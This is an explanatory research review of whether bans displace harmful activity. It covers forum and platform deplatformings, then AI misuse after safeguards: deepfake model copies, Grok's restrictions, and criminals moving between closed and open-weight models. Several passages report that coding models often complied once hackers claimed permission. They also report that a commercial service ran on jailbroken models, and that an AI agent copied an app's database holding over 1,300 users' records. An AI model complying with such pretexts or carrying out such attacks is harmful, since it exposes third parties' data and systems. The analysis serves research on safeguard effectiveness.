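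Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender or disabled people. It has always had its own website, so no social media company could close it. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian activist, who then launched a campaign to persuade internet companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks meant to overload it, dropped the forum on 3 September, and other companies followed.

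Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, had copied the forum's entire public history of 10.1 million posts and could watch the effects day by day. At first, the publicity doubled visits to the site. The forum then went offline for about a week in September and again in October. During these gaps, members moved to its Telegram channels, and they returned when the forum did. Posting at its main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly. (Lolcow Farm served here as the buffer area does in the weighted displacement quotient.)

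By the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. About 87% of casual users had left, but only half of the core members had. The campaigners had lost interest within weeks, and the forum's owner had founded a hosting company to keep it online. Vu and colleagues' records end two months after the forum's second return, so they can't show whether the decline lasted.

### Effects on the places people move to

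A small platform can look successful only because some of its users have nowhere else to go. In *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) studied Gettr, a close copy of Twitter that attracted many people Twitter had banned. They compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still used Twitter. On an average day, 53% of the banned group and 10% of the others used Gettr.

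The people in the second group had less need of Gettr because 69% of them used Twitter on an average day, so that fivefold difference doesn't show that a ban makes people more active. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the banned users were slightly less active on Gettr than they would have been on Twitter. Mekacher and colleagues could not check this because they had no earlier tweets from the banned group.

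They also found that people who used both Twitter and Gettr were more toxic on Twitter, where their median toxicity score was 0.09, than on Gettr, where it was 0.04. On Twitter these users could insult their political opponents, few of whom used Gettr. Abusive users who move to a fringe site may therefore reach fewer of their targets, even if their opinions stay the same.

Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation, was open from 2014 to 2020. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in Voat's equivalents of communities that Reddit had banned. Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate had 180 in the 90 days before Reddit's ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. For r/GreatAwakening, which promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory and which Reddit banned in 2018, the number rose from 3,727 to 36,051.

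Ahmed could not tell how many of these posts came from people who had used the banned communities. Monti and colleagues (2023) tried to trace individuals and found that only part of each community had moved. Members of r/GreatAwakening were more likely than members of r/fatpeoplehate to rebuild their former connections on Voat. They may have been more committed, but they also joined a larger site that already had QAnon communities, whereas Voat was tiny when r/fatpeoplehate's members arrived.

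New arrivals can also affect people who came to a platform for jokes or computer games. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues compared six general-interest communities on Voat with their Reddit equivalents. Average toxicity on Voat doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018. Over the whole period, Voat's community for funny posts was 1.81 times as toxic as Reddit's, while toxicity barely differed between the two technology communities. The Reddit communities were about 158 times more active, so even a small proportion of Reddit's users could overwhelm a community on Voat.

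The rise was gradual, however, and did not coincide with any particular ban. Voat's loose rules may have attracted hostile people regardless of what Reddit did, and Tomašević and colleagues could not distinguish banned users from other newcomers. They provide good evidence that these communities deteriorated, but only weak evidence that Reddit's bans caused this.

A few people leave a banned community for one that helps them reject its ideas. The subreddit r/exredpill supports people who want to leave the anti-feminist movements of the manosphere. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) used 48 other subreddits with similar kinds of members to estimate how active r/exredpill would have been without Reddit's bans. After Reddit banned r/Braincels in 2019, about 46 more of its former members than expected posted in r/exredpill for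 the first time. After the 2021 ban of r/MGTOW, 21 more did. Russo and colleagues found no clear effect when Reddit only "quarantined" communities, hiding them from searches and showing visitors a warning.

Most of the newcomers seemed sincere. In a sample of 200 of their comments, 94% neither attacked the recovery forum nor defended the manosphere. But r/Braincels had about 50,000 contributors over its lifetime and r/MGTOW more than 120,000, so the extra 67 people were fewer than one in 2,000 contributors. Others may have read the forum without posting or left the movement without visiting it. The paper gives inconsistent significance levels for some results, so these estimates need to be replicated.

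### Following the same people across platforms

Researchers who can follow individuals are less likely to mistake a change in who is posting for a change in behaviour. They also need similar people whom the ban did not affect, so that they can calculate

effect of the ban = change among affected people − change among unaffected people

This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the ban, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

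*Banned*, a working paper by Mitts (2021), shows how much the second term can matter. Mitts found about 30,000 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab, a site popular with the American far right that removes almost nothing. Between September 2020 and February 2021, Twitter suspended 2,200 of them, of whom 745 were posting on Gab. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average hate score of their Gab posts was 2.62 before suspension and 0.45 (17%) higher in the 90 days afterwards.

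But the score also rose by 0.30 among people whom Twitter had not suspended, in months that included a presidential election and the attack on the US Capitol. The estimated effect of suspension is therefore

0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15

which is too small to distinguish from chance. Two-thirds of the apparent effect was a general rise in hate on Gab. Over the first 30 days the estimate was 0.26, which is unlikely to be chance. When Mitts compared suspended users only with people who had posted similar amounts of hate on Gab before, the estimates were larger, at 0.45 after 30 days and 0.30 after 90, but the 90-day figure was still uncertain. The pattern resembles the short-lived reaction on Facebook.

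The clearest evidence of displacement comes from the closure of Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared 344 people who had used Parler in December with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites instead. All of them belonged to panels whose members are paid by the research company Nielsen to let it track their devices.

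Parler's closure reduced the chance that one of its users would visit the site on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. But it raised the chance of a visit to another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. These changes can't be added together, because someone who visited both Parler and another fringe site on the same day appears in both figures. The researchers found no significant change in the chance of visiting at least one fringe site, including Parler.

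Nielsen's records include people who only read, whom a count of posts would miss. But the researchers measured the effect only by whether someone visited a site on a given day, not by how long they stayed or what they saw. The closure may also have changed the comparison group's behaviour, for example if Parler's users made Gab livelier. In that case, the study would understate how much activity the closure displaced.

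### Why the conclusions differ

Suppose that 100 members of a banned community each used to post 10 hostile messages a week. After the ban, 60 stop posting, 10 stay on the original platform and post 2 each a week, and 30 move to a new site and post 15 each a week.

| Where a researcher looks | Hostile messages before | Hostile messages after | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 1,000 | 20 | A fall of 98% |
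| New site | 0 | 450 | A new hostile community |
| The 30 people who moved | 300 | 450 | A rise of 50% |
| All 100 people | 1,000 | 470 | A fall of 53% |

All four results are correct, but only the last measures the net effect on this group. Studies of the original platform tend to make bans look better because they count people who left as successes, while studies of the destination tend to make bans look worse because they leave out everyone who quit instead of moving. Following individuals helps only if researchers include those who didn't move. For The_Donald and Incels, the matched users were by definition people who had moved.

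The real studies divide in a similar way.

| What the researchers measured | Ban and study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | Reddit, 2015: Chandrasekharan and colleagues | Similar accounts | Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech |
| Original platform | Reddit, 2020: Cima and colleagues | Same users before the ban | 15.6% left; the rest were 6.6% less toxic |
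| Original platform | Leaders on Facebook: Thomas and Wahedi | Audiences not yet affected | People saw about 10% less hateful content |
| Original site and destinations | Kiwi Farms: Vu and colleagues | Earlier months and a rival forum | Activity fell by about half |
| Destination | Twitter to Gettr: Mekacher and colleagues | Gettr users still on Twitter | Banned users were five times as likely to be active |
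| Destination | Reddit to Voat: Tomašević and colleagues | Equivalent subreddits | Toxicity doubled in about three years |
| Destination | Reddit to Voat: Ahmed | Previous 90 days | Activity in equivalent communities rose sharply |
| Destination | Reddit to a recovery forum: Russo and colleagues | 48 other subreddits | 67 extra people joined |
| Same people across both | The_Donald and Incels: Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Their own earlier posts | They posted less; toxicity rose in The_Donald |
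| Same people across both | Twitter and Gab: Mitts | People not suspended | Hate rose at first; unclear after 90 days |
| Same people across both | Parler: Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Users of other fringe sites | No significant change in total use |

How effective a ban appears also depends on the outcome measured. The number of hostile posts can fall while the number of readers stays the same, and posts do less harm when fewer people see them. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) covers 165 bans of 101 well-known people. It uses measures of public attention that do not depend on any one social network, and finds that attention to these people fell overall. An influencer can therefore lose much of the general public's interest after a ban, even if loyal followers find the new account.

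### Respelled tags and coded language

People can also stay on a platform and change their wording. In 2012 Instagram began to block searches for some tags used to promote eating disorders, and to put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp* (a respelling of "thigh gap"), Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found that users had created misspelled versions of the blocked tags, and that the misspellings became more elaborate over time. The communities around these versions showed 15–30% more participation and support, and their posts contained more references to self-harm.

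This is good evidence of displacement, but it doesn't show that the block made matters worse. People who learned the new spellings were probably more committed from the start, like the people who followed The_Donald to its new site. The study also didn't measure how many teenagers searched for an ordinary tag, found nothing and stopped looking.

Ordinary words used as code are harder to block than misspellings, which are easy to recognise once a moderator has seen them. In 2016, after Google announced software to detect online abuse, users of the message board 4chan began to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu et al., 2017) studies the use of this code on Twitter. No platform could block the word "Google", so a filter has to judge each use from its context.

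Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, collected more than 300 expressions that have a harmless meaning for most people and a hostile one for insiders. When they replaced slurs in hateful sentences with these expressions, toxicity-detection software rated the sentences as less toxic. This is a problem for many studies of bans, because if people respond to a ban by expressing the same hatred in code, researchers who rely on word lists or toxicity scores may record an improvement. Simple searches can be unreliable even when people aren't disguising what they mean. When Ahmed used an automated search to find posts about moving from Reddit to Voat, only about 20% of the matches were correct, and the search missed 87% of the real cases.

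Many people who use coded language mean no harm. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen and colleagues interviewed TikTok users who disguised words because they feared the platform would wrongly hide their videos. "Unalive", for instance, can stand for "kill" or "suicide" in a video about preventing suicide. A platform that blocks each new code word will therefore also block some people whom its earlier filters treated unfairly.

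A code works only if other people understand it, so a tag that is too obscure for moderators may also be too obscure for potential recruits. Someone who rewords a request to a chatbot doesn't face this limit, because no other person has to understand the new wording and the user can define a code in the same message. Rewording is therefore probably easier with chatbots than on social media.

### Smaller reach or a more committed core

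Supporters of bans stress that banning a community reduces its reach. Critics reply that bans concentrate the most committed members in places with no moderation. A ban can have both effects, even if nobody becomes more extreme.

In a hypothetical forum, 900 casual users each write one hostile post a week, and 100 core members each write ten. If people left at the rates seen at Kiwi Farms, 117 casual users and 50 core members would remain. Core members would then make up 30% of the forum instead of 10%. The average number of hostile posts per person would almost double, from 1.9 to 3.7 a week, but the total would fall by two-thirds, from 1,900 to 617.

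The evidence that bans reduce reach is stronger than the evidence that they make individuals more extreme. The_Donald and Incels lost at least half of their contributors, Kiwi Farms lost most of its casual users, and Facebook's removals had their most lasting benefit among people with weak ties to the organisations. But toxicity clearly rose in only one of the two communities that left Reddit, and the reactions on Facebook and Gab either faded or became hard to detect within about three months.

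Parler is the main exception, and the simple model in which people switch to the easiest remaining route helps explain it. Its users had already found one fringe site, and several similar ones were a few taps away. When Reddit bans a community, its members lose a place on one of the world's most popular websites, where new people might come across them by chance, and no fringe site can replace that. A company that bans someone from a chatbot is in a position more like Amazon's with Parler. A fraudster who moves to another chatbot has no audience to lose, so a chatbot ban would probably reduce activity less than bans on large social networks have.

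The two readings also concern different harms. A smaller audience is a clear gain if most of the damage comes from recruitment or the volume of abuse. But if most of it comes from a few people who commit violence, the ban's value depends on how it affects those people, and little can be learned about that from averages. Even if researchers knew that none of the 344 Parler users in the Nielsen panels had gone on to commit violence, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about 0.9%, by the rule of three.

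In a better test, a platform that had already decided to remove 40 communities would remove them in random order over several months, so that those still waiting served as a comparison group. Before the first removal, researchers would need a panel like Nielsen's, with enough members of those communities, that recorded what people read as well as what they posted, including in private channels. They would have to follow all these members for at least a year, including any who moved to other platforms. If bans mainly reduce reach, total exposure to hateful material should fall and stay down, and fewer new people should join. If bans make committed members more extreme, those members should become more hostile than similar people in the communities still waiting, and the difference should last. To measure effects on violence, researchers would also need police records and victim reports covering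 far more people than any panel has included so far.

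## Records of AI misuse after safeguards and takedowns

Researchers have begun to look for displacement in AI misuse. The most careful work is on sexual deepfakes, in which AI puts a real person into a sexual image or video without their consent. People request and share these on public forums, so researchers can count the posts. Hackers and fraudsters are more secretive, and sources disagree about which AI models they use.

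### Deepfake forums after a major site closed

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) measured activity on two other sexual forums, which they call Website A and Website B, and on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, before and after these events. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake of a real person.

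All three sites also have sections for ordinary pornography, which the law and the closure should have affected much less. As in the study of age checks, the researchers built a synthetic control for each deepfake section from the site's other sections. The table shows how far each deepfake section departed from its control in the 23 weeks after the vote. The typical figures are rough averages for the whole study.

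| Section | Typical posts per week | Change per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 1,500 | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 900 | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 200 | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 500 | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | 10,000 | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The p-values come from a placebo test. The researchers treated each of a site's other sections in turn as if it were the affected one, and checked how far it departed from its own control. On Website A, the deepfake section stood out more than any of the 26 others, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan, only nine other sections were suitable, so the p-value could not have been lower than 1/10, however extreme the result.

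Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it. The increases are clear, but their cause is less certain. Website A's rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Its users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to British internet rules with a deadline on 16 March. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which complicates comparisons starting on 28 April. The controls are other kinds of pornography, so they can't account for growth specific to deepfakes. If a better video generator had appeared that spring, the deepfake sections would have grown faster than the others even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

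The study also doesn't subtract the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards the end, the whole increase can't have come from its contributors posting elsewhere at their old rate. Some of the new posts may have come from people who used to browse MrDeepfakes and now had to ask for what they wanted, and others may have been unrelated to the closure.

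Like the studies of Gettr and Voat, this one covers the sites people might have moved to. It is good evidence against a general decline in deepfake activity on those three sites, but it cannot establish the net effect. It also provides little evidence about enforcement, because websites did not have to remove images on request until May 2026, eight months after the data end.

MrDeepfakes was itself partly a product of an earlier ban. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit closed its deepfakes community.

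### Copies of the models that Civitai banned

Other companies have tried to remove the tools for making deepfakes. On the website Civitai, people share image-generation models and adapters, which are small files that modify a model, for example to reproduce one person's face. Training such an adapter takes about 20 photographs. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 221,304 adapters on Civitai in January 2025. About 15%, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people.

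Payment companies pressured Civitai, much as card networks had pressured spammers' banks. In April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site stopped people from earning money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find. A month later it banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

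Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and users organised to copy them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. That is about 15% of the 33,000 models. The share that survived is probably higher, since people could also keep copies on their own computers or share them privately.

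The copies broke Hugging Face's rules too. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the publication sent the company the addresses of the models it had reviewed. Hugging Face removed only some of them and had not banned the few users who seemed to have uploaded most of the collection.

Many copies of banned models were still available in 2026. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found, on eight sites, 23,947 models and adapters that their makers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. An archive site with no content policy listed 8,318 of them. About 12% were still available there after their original sites had banned them. The paper does not make clear whether this is 12% of the 8,318 or of all 23,947, so the number is about 1,000 or about 2,900.

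Wang and colleagues also describe a "mass migration" from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. But the archive only lists models from other sites and links to stored copies, so the sudden increase there is evidence that somebody copied a lot of models that day, but not that their makers left Civitai. The number of new models of these kinds on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

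Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could therefore remove many of the stored copies by acting against a few hundred accounts, although the uploaders could open new ones.

People who make deepfakes use copies of models that have been removed from their original sites. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 4chan's Adult Requests board between late January and early March 2026 and found working links to 1,451 sexually explicit models. Almost all (98.7%) were shared through one archive, and 63% of those had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. The 63% figure exaggerates how often removal fails, because the study counted only links that still worked and therefore left out models that had disappeared for good.

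There are some signs that the ban caused inconvenience. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 4chan user who complained in July 2025 that people now had to make their own celebrity adapters, and that those for two women were impossible to find. Mentions of models and other tools on the board studied rose briefly in July and August, which the paper calls "possible displacement". But the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare with. The June data are also incomplete, which would make July look busier even if nothing had changed.

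The same study suggests that small obstacles could matter, because many people who want deepfakes evidently can't make their own. The researchers' software found responses to only 62 of the 17,702 requests for images on the board. It missed some responses, but probably too few to change the conclusion that most requests failed.

The Civitai ban also did not address newer techniques that don't need an adapter. Cui and colleagues note that someone can now make a sexual image or video from a single photograph. Celebrities were once the easiest targets because so many pictures of them existed, but 55.8% of the deepfakes in this study showed non-celebrities. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (July 2026) reported a test by the research group AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without the testers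 trying to bypass a safeguard.

Taking away a financial reward may work better than removing files. Medeiros and colleagues found that many Reddit users who advertised "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, were earning credits for each new customer. In October 2025, the operator of the most-mentioned app claimed the right to cancel these credits. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Fewer people were promoting the app, but use of it may not have fallen, and some users moved to other apps.

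### Restrictions on Grok's image generation

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, may have been the easiest way to make a sexualised image of someone until early 2026. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced 3 million such images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Grok had limited some image generation on X after a public backlash.

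There is little public evidence about what Grok's users did after the restrictions began. Cui and colleagues found links to Grok on 4chan after that point, and a few cases in which people seemed to have got round the safeguards of general-purpose tools. But their data begin in late January, so they can't show whether 4chan received more requests after the restrictions than before. Open-weight models generated most of the 4chan images whose source the researchers could identify with a detection program.

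If the simple model of displacement is right, many of Grok's users would have stopped. Typing a request under someone's photograph took almost no effort, so it would have attracted people who cared little about the result. Installing an image generator takes much more. Even if some users moved elsewhere, a picture posted on an obscure forum may cause less harm than one posted publicly under the victim's own photograph. No data yet supports either prediction.

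### Which models criminals use

Security companies disagree about whether safeguards drive hackers and fraudsters away from closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. ReliaQuest (2026) reported in June 2026 that criminals now preferred uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral because safeguards on closed models kept interrupting their work. One forum member described OpenAI's GPT models as "unusable for a long time now". Two months later, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed chat logs recovered from hackers, who mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection and that the models often complied once a user claimed to have permission for the work.

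Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between what people say and what they do. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) also studied criminal forums and found the same wish to escape restrictions, but people who had tried running their own models were often disappointed. One seller of hacking tools called doing so "more of a burden than something productive", and closed models remained more useful even for people with openly malicious aims. ReliaQuest's announcement came some months later, so preferences may have changed, but complaints about a product are weak evidence that people have stopped using it.

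Each kind of record also includes some criminals and leaves out others.

| Record | Whom it includes | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | People who ask for help, complain or sell something | Skilled people who work quietly |
| Recovered chat logs | Careless users of tools that save a history | Careful users, and tools that leave no history |
| A developer's bans | Users of that developer's models whom it caught | Undetected users, and everyone who uses other models |

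Check Point Research describes a case that two of these records would have missed. One developer used a commercial AI coding tool to build VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Researchers first attributed it to a team working for months. Nothing in the malware revealed that AI was involved, and investigators learned how it was made only because the developer accidentally exposed the planning documents.

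Talos's logs came from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and became available because the hackers made mistakes. These tools mostly connect to closed models, so closed models will appear in the logs. The logs are much better evidence of how people behave after a refusal, because they include the user's next message.

In the recorded cases, users reacted differently when a model objected to misuse. A Spanish-speaking hacker was using an AI agent to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the model refused, the hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored one, a documented case of displacement. The new model did the work quickly, and in at least one case the agent copied an app's database, with the records of more than 1,300 users. Another user, who was building a tool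 to overload websites, kept arguing with the same model after it began to object. By then, the model had already written the basic tool.

Records of bans might be useful for studying displacement, because the developer knows exactly when it cut off access. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on its apparent threat, how much the model helped, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

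Guru and colleagues see this rise as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may have contributed. Displacement could produce the same rise. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model, 335 of them at medium risk or above. If 403 of the 665 low-risk users give up or move to another model, the share at medium risk or above rises from 33.5% to 56.1%, although nobody has become more dangerous. The analysis of the 832 accounts can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, and it describes what people did before the ban, not where they went afterwards.

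OpenAI's February 2026 threat report found that some attackers use several models, and other records confirm this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used Gemini and other AI tools to research people in Pakistan. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that investigators found both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents installed for one attacker. A ban disrupts an attacker who already uses two models much less than one who has to find and learn a new one.

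A banned user may also return to the same model without the developer knowing. Axios reports that some of the hackers in Talos's logs seemed to be using stolen business accounts. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent AI model, ran on jailbroken commercial models. A fraudster who switches from Gemini to Xanthorox might tell a forum that uncensored models are better while still using a closed model through someone else's account.

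The sources conflict less if criminals switch models one task at a time. A criminal can write most of a program with a closed model and use an open-weight one only for the parts the closed model refuses. ReliaQuest would then be right that criminals like having an uncensored model, and Talos's logs could still show that they use closed models for most of the work. The important figure would be the share of refused tasks that people complete elsewhere, but nobody has published it.

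### The cost of switching to an open-weight model

How much a refusal achieves depends on how much worse the alternative is. Suppose a closed model completes 80% of the tasks it accepts, and an open-weight model refuses nothing but completes only 60%. A criminal who can use only one of them should switch when the closed model refuses more than a certain share of requests:

break-even share = 1 − (open model's success rate / closed model's success rate) = 1 − 60/80 = 25%

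If the open-weight model improves to 76%, the break-even share falls to 5%. Safeguards drive people away sooner when the gap between the models is smaller.

Someone who can use both a closed model and an open-weight model would send the open-weight model only the tasks that the closed model refuses. Of every 100 refused tasks, the closed model would have completed 80, and the open-weight model completes 60. The refusals therefore prevent 20 successes and shift the other 60 to the open-weight model.

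In December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Criminals can face a wider gap, because the strongest open-weight models need expensive computers. Check Point Research observed that some forum users were running small models from 2023. The users' estimates for a good private system ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, plus three to twelve months of training. That would discourage an amateur, but a criminal business could afford it. A few people with working systems had also begun offering to answer forbidden requests for others, who would then have no set-up cost.

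The gap between closed and open-weight models also matters more for some tasks than for others. Open-weight models have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years, so a fraudster refused by a closed model loses almost nothing by switching to one. Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software may need abilities that only the newest models have, so a refusal can force an attacker to wait until open-weight models catch up. If the gap remains a matter of months, the wait will be about that long. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer.

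### Removing attack material before release

The developer of an open-weight model can try to make it less useful for crime before anyone downloads it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. In early December the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so Moonshot was trying to make the most capable open-weight model less attractive to criminals.

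The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 percentage points higher, and would have scored 57.5 points higher if Moonshot had not removed the material. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain. Even with the material removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much better alternative than its predecessor was for someone whose request was refused by a closed model.

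Filtering hacking material out of the training data would probably have only a modest effect. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming and knowledge of networks, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful to its customers. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material. For example, Cui and colleagues note that the developers of Wan, an open-weight video generator, reported filtering inappropriate content from its training data. Other people then fine-tuned Wan to produce sexual content, and it was used to make 66.5% of the deepfake videos that Cui and colleagues studied.

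Removal may still stop people who can't do that training themselves, at least until someone shares an altered copy. It also works when nobody recognises a request as malicious, so attackers can't defeat it by splitting a task into innocent parts. But it protects the public only to the extent that other developers do the same. If a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model without removing anything, attackers can download that one.

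### Data that would measure the net effect

Researchers could already make some of the missing measurements. Every file has a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that is identical for exact copies. Researchers could list the fingerprints of all the models a site is about to ban, then add up their downloads on every public site for the six months before and after the ban. A fall from 100,000 downloads to 20,000 would suggest that the ban had cut public distribution by 80%, even if copies remained easy to find. The total would miss private sharing and altered files, and researchers would have to avoid double-counting downloads when an archive repeats another site's figures.

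Chat logs could also reveal changes in criminals' choice of models, despite overrepresenting closed ones. Suppose that investigators are k times as likely to recover a log from a closed model as from an open-weight one. Then

observed ratio of closed to open = k × true ratio

If the recovered logs show 90 uses of closed models for every 10 of open-weight ones before a new safeguard, and 80 for every 20 afterwards, the observed ratio has fallen from 9 to 4, a factor of 2.25. As long as k has not changed, the true ratio must have fallen by the same factor, whatever the value of k. Talos could publish such counts with dates, although it would need enough logs to show that the change was not due to chance.

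Developers have information that outsiders lack. After banning an account, a developer could check whether the same payment card, phone number or device soon appears on a new account, and several companies could compare encrypted versions of these details. They could then report how many banned users returned or opened an account with a competitor within, say, 90 days. To estimate how many would have stopped anyway, they could also track accounts that narrowly avoided a ban.

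None of this would reveal what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Researchers would have to measure the harm itself, for example by regularly asking a random sample of people whether they have lost money to fraud or found a sexual deepfake of themselves. These surveys would miss victims who don't know that a deepfake of them exists. They would also need to be large, because a safeguard at one company might change the national total by only a few per cent, and other causes could easily change it by more.

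## How the law decides what was foreseeable

When someone is hurt and sues, a court has to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the injury, even if researchers haven't yet measured how well a safeguard works. No court expects a developer to have listed every use and misuse in advance. American judges and juries ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and they usually ask this after an injury. The European Union's AI Act also requires some developers to look for foreseeable misuse before they sell a system.

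### Three stages of a negligence case

Negligence law makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case.

| Stage | Question | Who usually decides | How courts describe the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant owe this person any care? | Judge | Varies by state, from a broad category to the particular injury |
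| Breach | Did the defendant take reasonable care? | Jury | As the range of dangers the conduct created |
| Proximate cause | Is the injury closely enough linked to the carelessness? | Jury | By its general nature, but with attention to the specific injury |

The best-known case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have predicted danger to a person in her position. A dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a general duty of care, and that courts should consider foreseeability when they decide proximate cause. Most American states still consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists, but Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do.

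At the breach stage, a jury considers how likely an injury was, how severe it could have been and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. A defendant who skips a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an injury without it and L is the loss the injury would cause. Suppose the translation company could pay a doctor $50,000 to check its medical vocabulary. If skipping the check creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury costing $20 million, the expected loss is $20,000 and the company isn't careless. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $200,000 and it is. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it shows why a developer needs an estimate of P, which tests on a sample can help to provide, more than a list of every possible mistranslation.

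Breach also doesn't depend on which accident follows. Abungu cites the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, yet they are equally negligent because both exposed others to the same dangers.

Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends. The injury must be of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless, and a claim can fail if the chain of events was too unexpected. Courts can interpret foreseeability broadly. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court considered the death foreseeable. Nobody would have predicted that sequence, but falling masonry is an ordinary danger of driving into a building.

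### Describing the harm broadly or narrowly

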